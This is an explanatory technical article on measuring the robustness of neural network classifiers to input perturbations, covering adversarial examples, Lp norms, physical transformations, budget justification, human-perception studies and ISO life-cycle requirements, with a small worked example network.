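# Measuring how input perturbations affect neural network outputs, from design to retirement

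## Background: networks, perturbations and the life cycle

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a number. An ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer, but a neural network's behaviour depends on numerical settings that an algorithm has fitted to example data. In use, its input always differs a little from anything its developers tested. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) notes that two medical scanner images of the same patient are never quite identical, because the patient lies at a slightly different angle, the light in the room changes, or the image-processing software adds random noise. Users of text systems make typing mistakes, and some people alter inputs on purpose to cause errors.

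All of these changes to an input are perturbations. Measuring their effect on the output is part of assessing a network's robustness, which ISO (2021) defines as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so engineers have to replace that goal with narrower questions that they can answer with a test or a proof.

### The network as a function

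For the purpose of measurement, a trained network is a mathematical function. ISO describes an image classifier as taking the pixel intensities of an image, computing a probability for each class on a fixed list (such as car or airplane) and returning the most probable label. As long as the settings stay fixed, the same image normally gives the same label, so the effect of changing a pixel can be studied as a property of the function.

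The function consists of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x is the layer's input, W the matrix of weights and b the biases, the layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Training sets the weights and biases.

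The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a classifier gives "car" 4.1, "truck" 3.8 and "airplane" 0.2, the decision is "car" and the margin is 0.3. When we perturb the input, we still calculate the margin for the class the network originally chose. The decision changes when this margin reaches zero.

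Real networks have too many weights for anyone to follow by hand, so a very small one will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which could be two sensor readings, and two classes, A and B. Its one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The output is g(x) = 2·h1 − h2 − 1, or written out in full,

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

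Class B has a fixed score of zero, so g is the score of A minus the score of B. The network classifies an input as A if g is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), the first hidden unit gives ReLU(1.5) = 1.5 and the second gives ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. The output is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the network classifies the input as A with a margin of 1.5.

The weights are small whole numbers, chosen rather than trained, so that readers can check every figure. The network is still non-linear in the way that real ReLU networks are. When x2 is larger than x1, the second hidden unit outputs zero, so the same perturbation can have a different effect there than at (1, 0.5).

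### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test data, which are examples kept out of training. This accuracy estimates how often the network will be wrong on new inputs from the same source. But it covers only the test examples themselves, so it doesn't directly measure how the network classifies inputs close to them. Researchers long assumed that a network that classified an image correctly would also classify nearly identical images correctly.

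Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption was wrong. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an optimisation routine to find approximate solutions. The search succeeded for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, an image classifier, they produced a set of pictures that a person could hardly tell from the originals, and the network labelled them all "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples.

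Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how far apart the two kinds of measurement can be. One network, trained on 30,000 digits, misclassified 2% of the test set. When the search altered the test digits by an average of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network misclassified all of them. Random noise of about the same size raised the error only to 2.2%. The 100% error rate was guaranteed, since the search continued until each digit was misclassified. The important results are how little distortion the search needed and how little random noise of that size raised the error.

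The digits altered to fool the first network also raised the error rate of a second, which Szegedy and colleagues had given the same design but trained on a different 30,000 digits. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.1% of the unaltered test set. When the researchers increased the distortion to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size gave an error rate of 2.7%.

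A network can be right on 98% of test digits even though every one of those digits has a nearby input that it misclassifies. The researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every test case. They said they did not know how often such inputs appear.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Consider a unit that adds up n inputs, with weights of average size m, where each input may change by at most ε, the budget. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget per input, the total change therefore grows with the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with every weight of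 size 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, the sum can move by 7.84. If each pixel instead moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is ε·m·√n, or 0.28. The example network has only two inputs, too few to show this effect.

The same argument yields a quick way of making adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method. For each input value, it works out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the network's error, and it moves every value by ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They also applied the method to a model with no hidden layers, trained to tell threes from sevens, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25. This much larger change is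 visible, but people can still read the digits.

Training on random noise gave networks little protection against adversarial examples. In these experiments, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that the method had altered. Networks trained on digits with random noise added did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. A developer who has measured the effect of random noise has therefore learned little about the effect of a perturbation chosen to cause errors.

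The linear account is disputed as an explanation of deep networks. It assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region of the input space, where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic still holds for a single weighted sum, and the method is still useful as a test. Research on adversarial perturbations continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looks back on a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and its title states that the problem affects most members of one widely used family of image networks.

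### Measurement over the life of a system

A single measurement describes one version of a network under one set of conditions, but both the network and the conditions change. ISO's standard on AI terminology (ISO, 2022) divides the life of a system into stages from conception to retirement, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks builds on these stages. The fullest account of what each stage requires is in ISO (2025), the draft of the series' third part, which covers statistical methods. ISO has since registered it as a final draft for formal approval. In the table, "domain of use" means the range of inputs and conditions for which the system is intended.

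| Stage | What it needs from a perturbation measurement |
|---|---|
| Inception | Developers specify the perturbations that the system must withstand, their intensity, and the measure and threshold that will apply. |
| Design and development | Developers describe the data, including its ranges and noise, and use this to plan the tests and settle any threshold still missing. |
| Verification and validation | Testers measure the effect of each perturbation across the domain of use, separately and in meaningful combinations, and compare the results with the thresholds. |
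| Deployment | Engineers check that a change of numerical precision or software for the target hardware has not pushed the network past a threshold. |
| Operation and monitoring | Operators collect fresh data from actual use and apply the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. |
| Re-evaluation | Assessors repeat the original measurements and record how the network and its domain have changed. |
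| Retirement | A final measurement completes the record, for the benefit of whoever designs the replacement. |

Some networks continue to learn while in use. For these, ISO adds continuous validation. After an update, the assessor measures robustness on both the new and the old data, since a network can get better on one and worse on the other.

The third stage joins two activities that are easy to confuse. Verification, in ISO's definitions, confirms by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose that the specification of a road-sign classifier requires a stable label when brightness changes by up to 10%. A test showing that the label is indeed stable within that range belongs to verification. If cars using the classifier drive into tunnels, where brightness changes by far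 more, the classifier can pass that test and still fail validation. (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of "validation data", meaning the examples that they use to compare candidate models during development. That is a different thing.)

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a set. ISO lists three possible results of an attempt: a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Formal verification is one source of evidence for the verification and validation stage, and ISO's draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems places formal methods alongside simulation and evaluation. A proof can show that the 10% requirement is met for the inputs it covers, but not whether 10% was the right figure to require.

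### Three choices behind every measurement

ISO's example of a formal question about a network is whether a classifier that has labelled an image "car" would give a different label if an arbitrary pixel changed. The perturbations here are changes to one pixel. The output change of interest is a different label, so a fall in the score for "car" does not count unless another class overtakes it. This is a worst-case question, because one pixel value that changes the label is enough to make the answer yes.

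An engineer who measures how input perturbations affect a network's output makes three choices, knowingly or not. The first is which perturbations to consider. Engineers often define this perturbation set with a norm, which expresses the size of each perturbation as a single number. The second is which change in the output to record: the decision, the margin, a probability, or an error in a predicted quantity. The third is how to reduce many results to one figure, by taking the worst, the average, or the probability of a failure.

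The example network shows how much turns on them. Let each of the two readings at (1, 0.5) be off by exactly 0.1, up or down, which gives four perturbed inputs:

| Perturbed input | h1 | h2 | Margin g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.6) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | A |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | A |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | A |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | A |

An engineer who records only the decision finds no effect, but the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.1 in the worst case. The average margin over the four inputs is still 1.5, so it does not show this drop. If the specification requires a margin of at least 1.2, one perturbation in four violates it.

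ISO's draft includes more than one of these summaries. It describes tests that compare average performance with and without the perturbation, tests that count the share of failing cases, and methods that estimate the probability of a violation. That probability depends on how likely each perturbation is, which is not in the table. It is one in four if the two sensors err independently and equally often in each direction. If a shared power supply makes both sensors read low together, the input is usually (0.9, 0.4) and the network breaks the requirement most of the time.

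## Describing the perturbation: norms, transformations and size

The example network's margin fell from 1.5 to 1.1 when both readings were 0.1 too low. If the two errors could add up to at most 0.1, the margin could fall no lower than 1.2. A specification therefore has to state exactly which perturbations it covers. Engineers usually do this with a norm, or with a parameter of some physical change, such as the angle of a rotation.

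### Four measures of size

Let δ be the perturbation, that is, the list of changes δ1, δ2, …, δn to the n input values. Four measures of its size are common:

- L0 = the number of values with δi ≠ 0
- L1 = |δ1| + |δ2| + … + |δn|
- L2 = √(δ1² + δ2² + … + δn²)
- L∞ = the largest of |δ1|, |δ2|, …, |δn|

The perturbation (−0.1, −0.1) has an L0 value of 2, an L1 norm of 0.2, an L2 norm of 0.141 and an L∞ norm of 0.1. L1 and L2 follow the formula Lp = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 value unchanged, but researchers treat it as one. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), work on adversarial examples mainly uses L0, L2 and L∞. The inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball whose radius is the budget ε.

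Each measure suits a different kind of fault. L0 suits faults that affect a few values but may change them completely, such as dead pixels or a failed sensor. L1 limits the total change, regardless of how it is spread across the inputs. It suits errors in which a particle detector records some particles in the wrong channel, since each misplaced count adds 2 to the L1 size. L2 suits random noise. If n values have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the L2 size is usually close to σ√n. L∞ suits faults with a guaranteed limit on the change to every value, such as a sensor's stated tolerance or the rounding error of an 8-bit image.

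The choice of measure affects the result even with two inputs. Near (1, 0.5), the example network simplifies to g = x1 + 3·x2 − 1, so an error in x2 changes the margin three times as much as an equal error in x1. The table gives the worst case for each measure. For L0, we assume that one reading can take any value down to zero.

| Perturbation set | Worst input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ at most 0.1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 1.1 |
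| L2 at most 0.1 | about (0.968, 0.405) | 1.18 |
| L1 at most 0.1 | (1, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| L0 at most 1 | (0, 0.5) or (1, 0) | 0 |

The general rule for the first three rows uses the dual norm. With a required margin of 1.2, the network passes under L1 but fails under L2 and L∞, even though the budget is 0.1 in all three cases. The L0 row describes a different fault. If either sensor fails and reads zero, the margin disappears.

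### Norm, units and number of inputs

The gap between the norms widens quickly as the number of input values grows. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A common L∞ budget for such images is 8/255 on a 0-to-1 scale, which lets each value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 size is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, and the L1 size is about 96.

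An L2 budget of 1.74 also allows one pixel to change from black to white. This moves its three colour values by 1 each, which has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. So this L2 ball contains both the single-pixel change and a faint change to the whole image, while the L∞ ball contains only the faint change.

The L2 size that a given L∞ budget allows grows with image size. In a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to about 12.2. An L2 budget carried over from small images would therefore allow only about a seventh as much change per value, if the change is spread evenly.

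Units are easy to confuse because software often rescales an image before the network receives it. If a preprocessing step divides each value by 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the original image becomes 32/255 at the network's input. A tester who applies 8/255 after this step is testing a change of only 2/255 in the original image. A usable budget therefore specifies the norm, the scale, the image size and the point in the processing chain at which it applies.

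### Inputs that have different units

Unlike pixels, the inputs to a bank's model may be on different scales. If age is in years and credit limit is in dollars, an L∞ budget of 1 allows an error of up to one year in age and one dollar in credit limit. Giving each feature j its own scale sj fixes this, and the condition becomes |δj| ≤ ε·sj for every j.

The scales can determine the outcome. If the example network's first sensor is accurate to 0.2 and its second to 0.05, the worst margin is 1.15. Swapping the sensors lowers it to 0.85, because the less accurate sensor now supplies the reading that affects the margin more.

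*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme of this kind for the bank Wells Fargo. The scheme multiplies random noise by the budget and by the feature's standard deviation. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, a 2% budget keeps 99.7% of the perturbations within 0.06. The noise can also have the same correlations as the original data, so if unemployment usually falls when inflation rises, the perturbed records mostly keep that pattern. An adaptive version makes smaller changes where records lie close together and larger ones where they are sparse.

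Whole numbers and categories need further rules. Prakash R and colleagues round a perturbed whole number to the nearest integer. Noise below 0.5 then has no effect, so they had to enlarge the noise for such features. Categories have no natural distance between them. "Foggy" seems closer to "rainy" than to "sunny", but a program can't use that difference until someone defines a distance. Changing the season while leaving the temperature alone may also produce a record that could never occur. Prakash R and colleagues advise caution with categories and allow only combinations that appear in the training data.

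Scaling perturbations by the standard deviation is reasonable for comparing how smoothly several models respond, but a claim about faulty data would need scales based on actual errors. The standard deviation measures how much customers differ from one another, which may not resemble the error in any one customer's record. For example, ages vary by decades across a bank's customers, but the bank rarely records an age wrongly.

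### Where norms and perception disagree

A perturbation can have a large norm even when a person would see no difference, although people often use norms to judge whether a change is too small to matter. For example, an image might have alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. If the camera moves by one pixel, every black value becomes white and every white value becomes black, but a person sees the same stripes. On a 32 × 32 colour image, this change has the largest possible size in all four measures, with values of 3,072 in L0 and L1, 55.4 in L2 and 1 in L∞.

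Rotating and shifting a photograph slightly can change almost all its pixel values without making it look different. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32 × 32 images that had been changed this way and still looked like the originals. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 size was at least 15.83 and the L∞ size was at least 0.87. Ordinary perturbation budgets exclude changes this large. This matters in practice because networks hardened against L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out.

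The opposite error occurs when a small perturbation removes the only detail that matters. Suppose that the only sign of disease in a greyscale scan is a spot of 3 × 3 pixels, brighter than its surroundings by 0.03. Erasing it takes an L∞ change of 0.03 and an L2 change of 0.09, so the erased version lies inside the usual L∞ ball of radius 8/255. A network that classifies the erased version as healthy is correct, but a test that requires the same output throughout the ball would record a failure.

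*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In a sensitivity example, the perturbation changes the network's answer but not the correct answer. In an invariance example, it changes the correct answer but not the network's. A network can give the same answer throughout a norm ball without producing invariance examples if every input in the ball has the same correct answer. If the ball crosses into another class, a network that is perfectly stable over it must misclassify some of the inputs.

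Sharif and colleagues tested how often this could happen with people as judges. They recruited 399 participants online and showed each of them one of three kinds of image: originals, versions altered to fool a network, or versions altered to fool both the network and people. For the L0 study, a team member edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels. In the other two studies, an algorithm altered 32 × 32 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

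| Size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two images at the same distance from an original can thus look very different to people. However, the experiment's L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and the researchers chose the L2 size of 6 because they found no accepted limit. They acknowledge that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people. The study therefore refutes the general idea that a small norm guarantees similarity, but it does not show that people can be fooled at the budgets most tests now use.

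Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to oversized budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which a strong model misclassified 2,629. People were about 25% less accurate on those 2,629 than on the unaltered versions. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, partly because of the human answers. They estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming that people would be right wherever the model was. 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for a test that includes images people can't classify either.

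*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to withstand perturbations to find image changes that would mislead people. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. That budget is much larger than 1.74, but spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by only 0.08.

### The case for norms

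Engineers still use norms, for good reasons. An L∞ ball sets a lower and an upper limit on each input value, independent of the others. Formal verification tools accept this kind of description, as DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam explain in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, where they adopt L∞ as their baseline. Two teams that use the same images and the same ε can also compare their results directly. A ball also includes small changes that nobody thought to list, which is useful when the source of future errors is unknown.

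Some norms are also better than others at distinguishing changes that alter an input's class from changes that don't. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) searched MNIST's handwritten digits for close pairs from different classes. One pair, a 3 and a 7, differed in only 63 of 784 pixels. The table compares this pair with a change of 0.25 to every pixel, which leaves a digit readable.

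| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 3 to the 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 at every pixel | 784 | 196 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

Only L∞ puts the readable digit closer to its original than the 7 is to the 3. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can work better in other examples, so this one supports using L∞ only for small, widespread changes, not for something like a sticker on a road sign.

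A norm ball is useful as a common, deliberately simple test of small independent changes. A report is misleading if it presents this test as covering every change that people would consider harmless.

### Sets defined by a physical parameter

If the expected change has a known cause, engineers can describe the cause directly. They write the perturbed input as T(x, c), where T is a transformation and c its parameter, and let c vary over a stated range. Typical cases for images are:

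- brightness: add the same number β to every value, with β between −b and b
- contrast: multiply each value's distance from the average by α
- rotation: turn the image by an angle θ and interpolate the new pixel values
- blur: average each pixel with its neighbours, using weights whose spread sets the strength

After changing brightness or contrast, the software clips any value outside the permitted range. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the L∞ ball has 3,072 independent directions, while the brightness set has one.

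On the example network, a brightness shift of β gives the input (1 + β, 0.5 + β) and changes the margin by 4β. A shift of −0.1 therefore lowers the margin to 1.1, the lowest value in the L∞ ball of radius 0.1. A 40% increase in contrast moves both readings away from their average of 0.75, giving (1.1, 0.4) and a margin of 1.3. Both changed inputs lie in the L∞ ball, so a proof that the margin stays at or above 1.1 throughout the ball covers both transformations. But a network that withstands brightness and contrast changes may still fail when only one sensor's reading is wrong.

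DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tried to verify small networks on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. For one X-ray network, the tools found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and only 1 under L∞ perturbations, and the researchers concluded that brightness shifts expose more severe failures. The counts don't support this conclusion because the budgets differed: brightness shifts of 5 and 10 steps out of 255, but L∞ budgets of 1 to 5 steps. At equal budgets, the L∞ ball contains every brightness shift, so it cannot contain fewer failures. The brightness results are still useful because a hospital may encounter such images, while many L∞ perturbations are patterns that no scanner would produce. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also note that brightness shifts are awkward to handle in standard tools, which are designed for independent limits on each pixel rather than one shared number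 that links them all.

Someone must still decide which transformations to include. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards to computer vision and kept the 954 entries that apply to single images. Of 50 transformations in two software collections, 45 matched an entry on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. The researchers then took one transformation per hazard, which left eight, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression. This procedure records why each transformation is in the test, but it can only select transformations that someone has already programmed.

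A parameter is also an unreliable measure of how much an image has changed. Hu and colleagues observe that brightening a dark image can make objects easier to see, while the same setting can hide objects in a bright image. They therefore score visual change from 0 to 1, as 1 minus Visual Information Fidelity, an existing index that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, are instead scored 0.

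*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Shen and colleagues found that the five preset levels of a widely used corruption benchmark leave parts of the scale untested, so they sampled parameters at random and then sorted the images by visual change. People were about equally robust to different kinds of noise, but the networks were not, so two perturbations that look equally severe can affect a network differently. The index works only for changes to pixel values, and Shen and colleagues say that rotations and other geometric changes still need a suitable measure.

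Recent benchmarks face the same difficulty. *RobustSpring* (2025), which tests systems that estimate motion and depth from images, sets the strength of its corruptions with SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. It uses an SSIM of 0.7 for changes of colour, blur, quality and weather, but 0.2 for noise, because those values looked about equally strong. Participants were then asked which of three corrupted versions seemed reasonably corrupted, and their answers agreed with the chosen strengths in 87% of 140 comparisons. This small study gives modest support for the chosen values, but the need for two values shows that the same SSIM doesn't represent the same apparent strength for every corruption. Sharif and colleagues had already found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two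 different animals.

Realistic sets of perturbations may also have to differ by task. *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) studies systems that judge how hands handle objects. Many of these judgements depend on fine details, such as whether a hand is touching an object, and the researchers expect different judgements to fail under different conditions. For example, blur could hide the point of contact but leave the object easy to identify.

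### Combining perturbations

Real perturbations occur together. Suppose a shared fault can shift both of the example network's readings by up to 0.1, and each reading also has its own error of up to 0.05. The shared fault alone can lower the margin to 1.1, and the individual errors alone can lower it to 1.3. Together they can produce the input (0.85, 0.35), where the margin is 0.9. If the specification requires a margin of 1, the network therefore fails a test of the combined perturbation even though it passes a test of each type alone.

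The order of the transformations also matters. A lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so a simulation should apply blur first. Applying it second would smooth the noise away and make the test too easy. Testing every combination is impractical, since five transformations at ten levels each give 100,000 combinations per image. Testers have to choose combinations of transformations that share a cause, such as darkness, which both lowers brightness and increases sensor noise.

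Sharif and colleagues explain why combining several measures may still fail to capture what people mean by "similar". Suppose two conditions each exclude some harmless changes and admit some harmful ones. Requiring both conditions excludes at least as many harmless changes as either one alone, and accepting inputs that meet either condition admits at least as many harmful changes.

### Justifying the budget

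The perturbation set also needs a size. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) requires a test plan to define the data ranges, data types and edge cases, but the engineer must choose and justify the numbers. There are four main sources of evidence for choosing the size, and each has a serious weakness.

**Sensor tolerances.** If a manufacturer guarantees each reading to within 0.1, the L∞ budget is 0.1 in that sensor's units. This budget is easy to document and audit. But the tolerance describes a working sensor under stated conditions, so it doesn't cover dirt, ageing beyond the stated limits or a broken cable. Such faults need their own perturbation set, because a single failed sensor can remove the example network's whole margin, as the L0 case above shows.

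Engineers can base the perturbation budget on variation observed in the field by recording the same scene or patient repeatedly and choosing a budget that covers, say, 99% of the differences. These recordings capture effects that datasheets don't list, including correlations between inputs, but they miss conditions that didn't occur during recording. Even if 300 independent, representative recordings all stay within the budget, up to about 1% of future cases could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Repeated measurements can also differ because the patient has changed. If testers treat that difference as noise, they will require the network's output to stay constant when it should change.

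**Distance between classes.** A budget should not be so large that the ball around an image of one class reaches images of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest training image with a different label. They proved that if every such distance is at least 2r, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of its nearest example can be fully accurate and robust within radius r. A perturbation of less than r moves an image less than halfway to any other class, so the nearest class stays the same. The last column of the table gives half the smallest distance, which is the largest r that meets this condition.

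| Data set | Usual L∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All the usual perturbation budgets fit within the distance between classes, although the margin is fairly small for SVHN. Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicate or very noisy examples from two of the data sets. They measured only the images in the data sets, not every image the classes could contain.

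The more basic objection is that an image between two photographs does not always share the class of the nearer one. Sharif and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by 0.1, which is within the 0.106 in the table, yet people's accuracy fell to 36%. Class distance therefore sets an upper limit on a reasonable budget, but it does not show that every smaller change preserves the correct answer, or that changes of that size occur in practice.

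Hu and colleagues require that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either. To find where people's performance drops, they showed about 2,000 participants images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each image contained a car. For each of the eight transformations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five answers per image. They sorted the pairs by visual change and used a statistical test to locate the level at which performance dropped. For accuracy on ImageNet photographs, this threshold was 0.84 for frost, 0.87 for brightness and 0.48 for random changes of colour. These thresholds allow far larger changes than the barely visible ones in most norm-based tests.

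Such thresholds depend heavily on the experiment. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 and that for JPEG compression from 0.94 to 0.60. Hu and colleagues say that a threshold applies only to the kind of images that produced it. Drivers can look at most things for longer than 200 milliseconds, and they have to do more than tell cars from other objects. Human eyesight also need not set the limit for every system. A car whose camera fails in fog whenever human eyesight does may meet this requirement and still be unsafe.

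Engineers can use tolerances and field records to estimate how large perturbations become in use. They can then compare this with the largest perturbation under which it is still reasonable to require a constant answer, which they can estimate from class distances and human experiments. If low sun on a wet road regularly makes cars impossible for anyone to recognise in the images, no value of ε will produce a sensible requirement for the camera's network. The system then needs another sensor, or its developers have to exclude those conditions from the domain of use.

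## Describing the output change: stability and sensitivity

After fixing the perturbation set, an engineer must still define what counts as a change in the output, and that choice can determine whether the network passes. Suppose the example network is tested around (1, 0.5) with an L∞ budget of 0.3, so each reading may be off by up to 0.3. The margin ranges from 0.3 at the worst input, (0.7, 0.2), to 2.7 at the most favourable, (1.3, 0.8), but the network classifies every input in the ball as A.

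### Labels, margins, probabilities and quantities

| What the engineer records | At (1, 0.5) | Worst case in the ball | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | A | none |
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.3 | down by 80% |
| Probability of A | 0.82 | 0.57 | down by 0.24 |
| g as a predicted quantity | 1.5 | 0.3 or 2.7 | off by 1.2 |

The third row applies the softmax function, which most classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. If class A has score g and the other class has score 0, softmax gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The last row treats g as the output of a regression network, which predicts a quantity such as a temperature. An increase in g then counts as much as a decrease, whereas in a classifier a larger margin only strengthens the classification.

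Probabilities can hide changes when the network is confident. If the margin fell from 8 to 6.8, which is also a loss of 1.2, the probability of A would fall by less than 0.001. Labels hide even more, but they can also be too detailed. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), which covers fault detection in space systems, groups the classifier's outputs into two categories to focus the analysis on whether the system detects an anomaly. Under this grouping, a perturbation that makes the network confuse one fault with another does not count as a failure.

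Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions of robustness. Each one must hold for every perturbation within the budget:

- classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score
- strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct class stays above a value η, such as 0.52
- standard robustness: the output moves by at most δ
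- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most L times the size of the perturbation

The second definition implies the first if η is above 0.5. With a lower η, another class could have a higher probability than the correct one.

Casadio and colleagues use a hypothetical image of a 7 to show how the definitions can conflict. The network gives the 7 a probability of 51%. If a perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label changes to 9, although the output barely changes. If another perturbation raises it to 91%, the output changes a lot but the label stays the same. They conclude that engineers should avoid the two class-based definitions where possible, partly because a small perturbation of an ambiguous image sometimes ought to change its class.

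That advice depends on how the output is used. If a car brakes whenever the label is "pedestrian", a fall in that label's probability from 51% to 49% matters, but a rise from 51% to 91% does not. If the car combines the probability with a radar signal, the rise may matter more.

The conflict also appears in their measurements. They trained small networks on greyscale pictures of clothing and used Marabou, a formal verification tool, to check 200 test images with an L∞ budget of 0.1. One network met the standard definition on 100% of the images but kept the correct class on only 34%. On traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. This happened because they had set δ to 10, on scores that could range from −100 to 100. If every score may move by 10, the leading score can fall by 10 while a rival rises by 10, so the limit guarantees an unchanged class only if the leading score starts more than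 20 ahead. Images that the network misclassified before any perturbation also fail the class-based test.

A definition therefore needs a reference point. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) defines classification robustness in two ways. The first requires all nearby inputs to receive a specified class, and the second requires only that they all receive the same class. A network that labels a photograph of a cat and all nearby inputs "dog" meets the second definition. Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare perturbed outputs with the network's own original output, which keeps robustness separate from accuracy, but a report that uses this comparison has to give the accuracy as well.

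### Detected boxes

An object detector returns a box around each object, and a perturbation can move the box without changing the label. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which boxes of area 6 and 9 overlap in an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1), or 1/14.

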